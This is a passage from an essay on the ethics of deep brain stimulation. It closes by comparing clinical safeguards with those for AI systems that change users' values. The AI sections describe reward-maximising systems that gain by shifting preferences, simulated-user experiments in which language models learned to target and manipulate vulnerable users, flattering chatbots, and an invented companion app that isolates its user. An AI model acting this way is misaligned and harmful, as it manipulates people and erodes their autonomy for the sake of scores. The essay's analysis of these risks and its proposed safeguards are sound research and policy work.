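Deciding how long an off period should last is therefore difficult. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects of DBS can take up to a few hours to wear off, but an off period of that length would have been much too short to reveal the relapses in the depression trial. A longer test exposes the patient to more risk. Meier and D'Sa consider such tests less suitable for psychiatric patients, who may become extremely distressed or dangerous to themselves or others.

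An off period can show whether a patient's relief still depends on the current and whether she wants the same things without it, but not which of two conflicting wishes to trust. Even with the current off, she remembers being stimulated, so she never quite returns to her earlier position. The Dutch man's case shows that the off state is not always the worse one for making decisions. Meier and D'Sa also imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer, and whose stimulator lowers her mood. She refuses a difficult operation that might remove the cancer when the stimulator is on, but feels able to face the surgery when it is off. She has capacity both times, but her pessimism under stimulation gives her doctors a reason to discuss the decision with her again.

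### Treatment that continues by default

Joan's stimulator will keep running if she, her husband and her neurologist do nothing. Pugh and colleagues contrast this with daily medication. Someone who takes a pill every morning chooses to continue, if only out of habit, and often does so when the last dose has partly worn off. A patient with a stimulator has to decide to stop, and she makes that decision under the influence of the treatment.

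The contrast is weaker for some drugs. Fluoxetine can remain in the body for weeks, so a patient who misses a pill learns little about what she is like without the drug. Some stimulators also require regular action. MA has to keep charging his, but he could be suicidal a day after stopping, so he is hardly reconsidering whether the treatment suits him each time he charges it.

The default matters most when a treatment makes someone indifferent. An apathetic patient on pills might forget to take them and discover what she is like without them, but a stimulator keeps running, so her doctor should ask her regularly whether she wants to continue. Programming the device to switch itself off unless she renewed her consent would be far riskier, as MA's weekend shows.

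### A little happier

Most disputes about stimulation concern patients who want to keep a change that others dislike. A 33-year-old man in Tübingen, Germany, wanted more of one. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for severe OCD and generalised anxiety disorder, and the treatment had worked fairly well. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives these results:

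| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal (no figure given) | Roughly normal (no figure given) |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall naturally. The man went home with the stimulator at 3 volts, came to check-ups for a short time and then disappeared.

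Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, use the case to ask whether there should be a limit. They hold that the benefit of such stimulation comes in degrees and a change of settings can turn healthy enjoyment into hypomania or mania. Doctors should therefore examine how a mood affects each part of a particular patient's life. They find no convincing objection to enhancing happiness as such, even in healthy people. They object that nobody has shown that stimulation benefits healthy people, that it could cause severe harm and that it is expensive.

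Schermer discusses a young Dutch woman who had DBS for OCD. Her compulsions did not diminish straight after the operation, but at one stimulator setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to keep it. He told her his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

### Who should set the level

The best argument for letting the Tübingen patient decide is that he had an anxiety disorder, and 4 volts was the only setting at which he reported no anxiety. The extra happiness, which Synofzik could call an enhancement, came with the complete relief of a symptom he was treating. The patient's request is also hard to dismiss as induced approval, because he made it at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal. He had, however, experienced 4 volts the day before, and people who remember a drug fondly are not always good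 judges of whether to take more.

Synofzik had good reasons for caution. The margin for error was small, since one more volt raised the man's anxiety from nothing to 7, and a few minutes in a clinic can't show how someone would live at 4 volts for months. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered DBS for depression, tells Frank that she takes patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She expects people stimulated in the reward system to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates another part of that system, answers that he has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated there.

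A smaller increase, with an early check-up and a relative's report on his behaviour, would have been a reasonable compromise. The refusal may also have contributed to his disappearance, after which Synofzik could no longer monitor his mood.

Schermer rejects the simple argument that happiness is outside the scope of medicine, because doctors already try to improve patients' quality of life. Even so, Schermer thinks stopping the Dutch woman's treatment was probably justified. If her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends, her life may not have gone any better, however cheerful she felt. Schermer allows that she might have been competent and that the wish might have been her own, if she knew where her happiness came from and identified with it. But a competent request doesn't oblige a doctor to provide treatment.

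Later interviews with Denys's patients weaken the case for switching off the woman's stimulator. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015), which Denys co-wrote, reports that some people whose OCD scores had hardly changed thought their lives had become much more liveable. For some, this made the difference between being suicidal and not. If the woman's happiness had lasted, it might have been a considerable benefit even if her compulsions had stayed the same.

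Her case also differs from the Tübingen patient's because Denys took away something she already had, while Synofzik declined to add something. Meier and D'Sa hold that if patients have decision-making capacity, clinicians may advise them to change their settings but can't insist on it. They are discussing tests of consent, but the same principle suggests that Denys should have kept the setting for a trial period, unless it was dangerous or prevented him from treating her OCD. A patient should have a nearly absolute right to less stimulation and a weaker claim to more. There seems to be little reason for anyone but the patient to choose the setting within a range that a clinician considers safe.

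### Controllers and adaptive stimulators

Handheld controllers let many patients make small adjustments themselves, usually within limits that a clinician has programmed. A 1986 case recounted in Nautilus shows why the limits matter. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a device that let her stimulate herself and adjust the strength. She found the stimulation erotic, particularly near full power. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, spent whole days pressing the button, gave herself an irregular heartbeat several times and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family finally pressured her to get help.

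One extreme case can't show how often patients would misuse a controller, and this patient's device allowed far more than a modern clinician would. But her stimulation was fully reversible in the technical sense, since she could have stopped it at any time. This did not protect her, because the stimulation increased her desire for more of it.

Doctors have begun to use adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulators in ordinary care. These devices deliver pulses only when they detect disturbed brain activity. SmartHealth reports that in January 2025 Amsterdam UMC became the first hospital in the world to use one outside a study, in a patient with a movement disorder. Patients who already have a suitable implant need only a software update. Constant stimulation can cause side effects, including changes in behaviour. The neurologist Martijn Beudel hopes that less stimulation will reduce side effects,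 but he wants research on whether all patients would benefit. The US FDA approved an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025.

Adaptive stimulation for mood is at an earlier stage. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, published in 2026, describes 26 patients with severe depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring area. Slow rhythms in the neighbouring area predicted how well patients would respond up to a year later and also tracked passing anxiety. Researchers are exploring whether such signals could control a stimulator.

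Someone would still have to set the stimulator's goal. If engineers had programmed the Tübingen patient's device to minimise his anxiety, it would have settled at 4 volts, and his happiness would have reached the top of his rating scale. If they had programmed it to keep his mood normal, it would have stayed at about 3 volts despite his request, and no one would have discussed this with him. A patient who disliked the result would need to ask for a different rule, which is harder to describe to a doctor than wanting a little more or less current.

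### Losing the device

Patients sometimes agree to have their electrodes removed. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* describes a patient who received a second implant after the first had not helped. The report suggests considering this after 18 months without a response, and describes DBS as reversible partly because the electrodes can be removed. But removal requires another operation with its own risks, and a patient may not want it.

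Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, took part in a trial of an implant that recorded her brain activity, without stimulating it, and warned her of seizures. It gave her the confidence to live more freely, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it against her wishes. She still grieved for it years later, so her judgment of the implant, like Tess's of Prozac, did not depend on still having the treatment.

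A patient can also lose the use of a stimulator that is still in her body. When Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019, more than 700 people lost the company's support. Brain stimulators also need continuing support, because their batteries run down. In the trial by Holtzheimer and colleagues, 9 of the 17 patients needed a new battery, after an average of 72 weeks of stimulation, and most of the nine had felt slightly more depressed before the replacement. If nobody pays for a new battery, the treatment ends even though nobody decided to stop it.

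*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* reports that a failed stimulator battery always makes movement worse in Parkinson's patients, but that most of those studied stayed stable or deteriorated only briefly. A small minority develop a withdrawal syndrome that can be fatal.

Anyone recruiting people for a trial should tell them who will pay for batteries and repairs if it fails. A participant who responds well has the most to lose when the money runs out, and she can't know before the operation whether she will respond well. A small company can't promise to maintain every experimental device forever, and it would be wrong to leave in an implant that had become dangerous, but neither point justifies withholding this information.

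## Clinical safeguards and AI that changes people's values

A DBS team can settle many questions before it operates, such as who will pay for the stimulator's next battery. Expert groups, lawmakers and trial teams have proposed rules for other questions, including how to notice that a patient's values are changing and what to do about it. Some of these rules might also suit AI systems that talk with the same person for months.

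### Safeguards around brain surgery

Much of the guidance rests on expert agreement. *Scientific and ethical issues related to deep brain stimulation* (2009) lists 16 points that experts agreed on at a two-day conference about trials for disorders of mood, behaviour and thought. Members of psychiatric and neurosurgical societies wrote worldwide guidelines, *Consensus on guidelines for stereotactic neurosurgery for psychiatric disorders* (2014). These call for experienced teams from several disciplines, proof that other treatments have failed, long-term follow-up, and reports of good and bad effects for every patient.

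Some evidence supports requiring experienced teams. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Torres Díaz, Ayerbe Gracia and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of 519 patients in which complications fell from 23% of the first 100 cases to 7% of the last 100. These were problems such as infections and broken leads, so the figures don't show that experienced teams are better at protecting a patient's values.

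**Independent review.** In California, three doctors besides the patient's own must examine the patient and agree unanimously before psychosurgery. In the Australian state of Victoria, a tribunal decides within 30 business days, and no parent or guardian can consent for the patient, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness*. Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, point out that a tribunal may also refuse treatment to a patient who wants it and is able to consent. They compare the laws without measuring how patients fared under them, so the case for review rests on judgement. Many of these laws would not give Joan a review, because they cover surgery for mental illness and she has Parkinson's disease.

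**Recording patients' values** is a safeguard with better support. Merner and colleagues asked patients which characteristics they most feared losing, and 52 of the 54 eligible patients took part. Patients' ratings were stable between 6 and 12 months (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), and their care partners' ratings tended to move in the same direction. Clinics can evidently make a usable record, but nobody has yet shown that having one leads to better decisions about stimulation settings.

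*Best practices for clinical trials of deep brain stimulation for neuropsychiatric indications* (Tremblay-McGaw, Hamlat and colleagues, 2025) recommends two consent visits at which the patient explains the trial back to the staff. The paper draws on only six participants, followed for more than five years. Some came to believe that the team had found a good setting and was withholding it, so staff had to explain the uncertainty again. Torres Díaz and colleagues argue that there is no solid evidence of lasting personality change, and recommend "dynamic" consent, which continues during treatment. A consent form could list apathy, elation and changed interests as possible effects and state that nobody knows how often they last.

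Tremblay-McGaw and colleagues want every participant to have a "study partner", an informant whom staff can ask about symptoms and side effects. The evidence for this is indirect. Relatives sometimes notice impulsiveness that patients miss, but they have their own interests.

The best evidence for gradual adjustment comes from individual patients such as Mr. D, who became giddy when stimulated at one electrode contact but tolerated it after clinicians increased the stimulation slowly. In psychiatric trials, staff may see a participant up to three times a week while looking for a suitable setting.

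Torres Díaz and colleagues find no evidence that typical candidates with depression or OCD lack capacity before surgery, so later capacity checks probably matter more. According to *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation*, if a patient has lost capacity and is causing severe harm, the team may change the settings without consent, provided the change is proportionate and nothing milder would work. Once capacity returns, the patient decides what happens next.

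**Stopping rules.** Tremblay-McGaw and colleagues want trial protocols to state in advance when a deteriorating participant must leave a sham phase. Relapses during off periods are good evidence that such rules are needed, but where to set the threshold remains a matter of judgement.

**Long-term follow-up.** In Victoria, a psychiatrist must report the outcome within three months of surgery and again at 9 to 12 months. Some experts advise following patients for ten years or more, though it is unclear who would pay. *Ethical issues for the further development of psychiatric deep brain stimulation* (Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues, 2021) says that the small number of patients makes it harder both to gather evidence and to protect the people treated.

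### How a system can gain by changing the person

Engineers often train AI systems to maximize a score that represents what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens if the system can change what people want. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the score that a person in that state would give an action. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may earn different scores at different times.

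In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score the theories at −100. Once he believes them, he would score them at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that Bob scores each step as the person he is at that moment. Showing him the theories n times then earns

−100 + 100 × (n − 1).

The total score is 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 2,800 for thirty. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have rejected this at the start. Maximizing the score leads to this strategy even if the system has no separate goal of changing him. The later points come from approval that the system induced in Bob, and training rewards the system for inducing it.

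Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to this objective, which adds up R_θ using the person's current state at each step. Using the person's initial state throughout instead would protect Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories, the system will keep showing them to him, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy thoughts might encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

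Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system should often do nothing. Shortening the period over which the system adds up its score removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. The right objective can't be identified from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe both unwanted and welcome influence. For example, the person being influenced could be a depressed man who hates his therapist's exercises at first and later values them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

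Matija Franklin and colleagues called for a science of preference change in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also argue that people have preferences about how their preferences should change. Joan could have recorded such preferences before her operation. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023) assumes that human values are malleable and that some ways of changing them are legitimate. An AI system could therefore do harm by causing illegitimate change or by preventing people from developing new values in legitimate ways. A rule against all influence would avoid causing illegitimate change but might also prevent legitimate change.

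The incentive also appears in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Simulated users are not people, but the result suggests that a company could test its product on typical customers and miss the manipulation.

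### What conversation with AI changes

Most experiments with real people have measured opinions after short exposure to AI. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied political persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a month-long trial of chatbot use. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) also ran a month-long trial, using models they had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees.

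| Study | People | Exposure | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | One conversation | No persuasive conversation | Attitudes moved towards the AI's position; 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month in those followed up |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 | One exchange about a personal conflict | A less flattering AI | Flattered users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
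| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | Other voices and topics, but no group without a chatbot | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 | Up to four weeks | Models that sought a relationship less | Enjoyment declined while attachment grew |

The political experiments are strong evidence that a conversation can change an opinion, because they were very large and used random assignment. In those experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But a shift in opinion on one policy is much smaller than a change in values, and more than half of that shift was gone within a month.

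The result from Kirk and colleagues is closer to what happens to patients. Their participants increasingly wanted AI companionship as they enjoyed it less, which resembles the separation of wanting from liking in addiction. Their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted. A month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it.

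Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, even though it had made them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, and users tended to rate conversations more favourably when the potential for distortion was greater. The study was observational and covered only conversations, so it can't show whose values changed. None of these studies measured a person's values before and after a year of daily conversation with an AI, the exposure that would best resemble DBS treatment.

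### Which safeguards carry over

Carroll, Franklin and Ammann argue that AI can change preferences and that designers must account for this. The comparison with brain surgery below goes beyond their arguments and is an inference from the clinical guidance.

| Safeguard | What it relies on in the clinic | Whether that holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | One patient and one planned operation | Not for each user, but reviewers could examine the product and its training target |
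| Record of values | A date before treatment | Partly: people can write one when they sign up, though other AI systems may already have influenced them |
| Consent naming change | Some knowledge of likely effects | A company can name the risk but has no good figures for long use |
| Informant | Someone who knows the patient and whom she accepts | Often not, because the conversations are private and some users have nobody close |
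| Gradual adjustment | A setting that one clinician controls | Yes for updates, which a company can give to a few users first |
| Capacity checks | A clinician who meets the patient | Rarely, and most adult users would pass |
| Stopping rules | A team that can detect harm and act | The company can act, but may lose money by doing so |
| Long-term follow-up | Repeated contact and a duty to report | Easy technically, but the company holds the data |

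Several of the gaps exist because most users are not patients. A diagnosis gives a doctor a reason to intervene and a rough idea of what improvement would look like. In OCD treatment, for instance, symptom scores should fall, and a change outside the illness counts as a possible side effect. A person who chats with an AI about work, politics and love has no target symptom, so there is no agreed way to separate the intended effect from other effects.

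A project funded by ERA-NET NEURON, a European research network, offers a test that doesn't require a diagnosis. Under this test, a personality change from a brain intervention is ethically problematic if it happens against the patient's will, harms the patient or someone else, reduces the capacity for autonomy, or diminishes valuable abilities. All four conditions could apply to a chatbot user, but it is difficult to find out whether they do.

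Off periods are also less informative with AI than with DBS. An AI company can close an account as quickly as a clinician can switch off a stimulator, but a belief that someone acquired in conversation doesn't disappear when the account closes. In this respect, months of conversation are more like psychotherapy or a psychedelic session than like DBS. A break may still show whether a person has come to depend on the AI, but her distress at losing it doesn't prove that it was good or bad for her.

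The conflict of interest is also sharper with AI than with DBS. Schermer warns that a few manufacturers supply the tools for DBS research and that disclosing a researcher's commercial ties does not remove the conflict. Even so, a neurologist usually treats the patient, rather than the company that built her stimulator, and her husband can see how she behaves at home. An AI company may design the system, choose how to score it, hold the only record of what was said and earn more when people use the product longer. If it also decides which changes count as harmful, nobody outside the company can check its decisions.

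A large number of users makes individual safeguards harder to provide but research easier. With ten million users, a harm to one in a thousand affects 10,000 people, far too many for tribunals to hear their cases one by one. But a company with that many users can randomly assign features and detect small average effects within weeks, an advantage DBS researchers have never had. The company would also have to look beyond average effects to find harm to a small susceptible group, like the 2% in the simulations.

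### A companion app

Priya, an invented user, has moved to a new city for work and begins talking to a companion app in the evenings. She wants to join a choir and visit her brother every month. Eight months later she talks to the app for two hours a night, has not joined the choir and finds her brother tiring. She says that the app understands her and that she used to pretend to like company.

The company trains the app on how long people stay and how highly they rate its replies. Priya ended the conversation early and gave it a low rating when the app urged her to go to a rehearsal, but she stayed when it agreed that other people were exhausting. Replies that separated her from her brother earned a better score, although no engineer decided to separate them. Her satisfaction now counts as evidence that the app is working.

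Priya may be right. Perhaps she always disliked choirs and is relieved to admit it, as Janet in the Dutch interviews believed that her bluntness was her real self. Priya would also pass any capacity assessment, so nobody has grounds to take the app away from her. A psychiatrist who tried would be treating loneliness as a lack of mental capacity.

The clinical safeguards that would help her most are the ones that leave the decision with her:

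1. When she signs up, the app asks which three things in her life she would be sorry to lose, as Merner and colleagues asked their patients. She names her brother, singing and her curiosity about people.
2. An organisation independent of the company stores her answers, and the company may not use them to increase her time on the app.
3. Every three months, that organisation shows her the answers and asks whether anything has changed and whether she is glad. If she likes, her brother can answer too.
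4. The company compares users of each new version with a randomly chosen group who keep the old one. It looks at contact with friends and at what people said they valued, as well as at ratings.
5. Before release, it tells outside reviewers how much decline in those measures would make it withdraw the version.

Priya might read her old answers and not mind that she has changed. She would have that right, and she would at least be making a decision about the change instead of drifting into it. She could also revise her answers, which avoids the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. The second step is the weakest part of the plan because somebody has to pay for an independent body and users have to trust it with intimate information. Chandler and colleagues raise the same worry about registries of psychiatric surgery.

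Existing rules cover a narrower danger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This procedure works like a stopping rule for a crisis, so it wouldn't apply to Priya, who isn't in one.

### The case for leaving ordinary influence alone

Many people would object that Priya's app is doing what friends, novels, churches and newspapers have always done. All of these change what people value, often without warning, and some make money from it. Nobody requires independent review of novels or long-term follow-up of churchgoers. Brain surgery needs special rules because it can cause a haemorrhage and because electrical current, unlike conversation, acts on a person without giving her reasons that she can reject.

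A safeguard that discouraged all change of belief could prevent people from learning that they are wrong. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI that argued against it, mainly with facts and evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief barely changed in people who discussed something else.

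Such safeguards also carry a political danger. Chandler and colleagues found a Utah law that makes it a crime to give anyone psychiatric treatment "for the purpose of changing his concept of, belief about, or faith in God". The law aims to protect belief, but officials who applied such a rule to conversation would have to decide which changes of mind were suspect. Strict rules can also drive people elsewhere. For example, Australians from states that banned psychosurgery applied for it in Victoria.

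These are good reasons not to require a licence, a diagnosis or a capacity test before an adult may talk to an AI, but they are less persuasive as a defence of how a company trains it. A novelist can't rewrite a book every night to match what kept each reader reading, and a friend who tried to make Priya need him would be a bad friend, however much she enjoyed his company. An AI system that answers occasional questions probably needs few safeguards beyond honesty about what it is. The case for outside testing and follow-up is strongest for systems that remember their users, talk to them daily and are scored higher when users come to want more of them.
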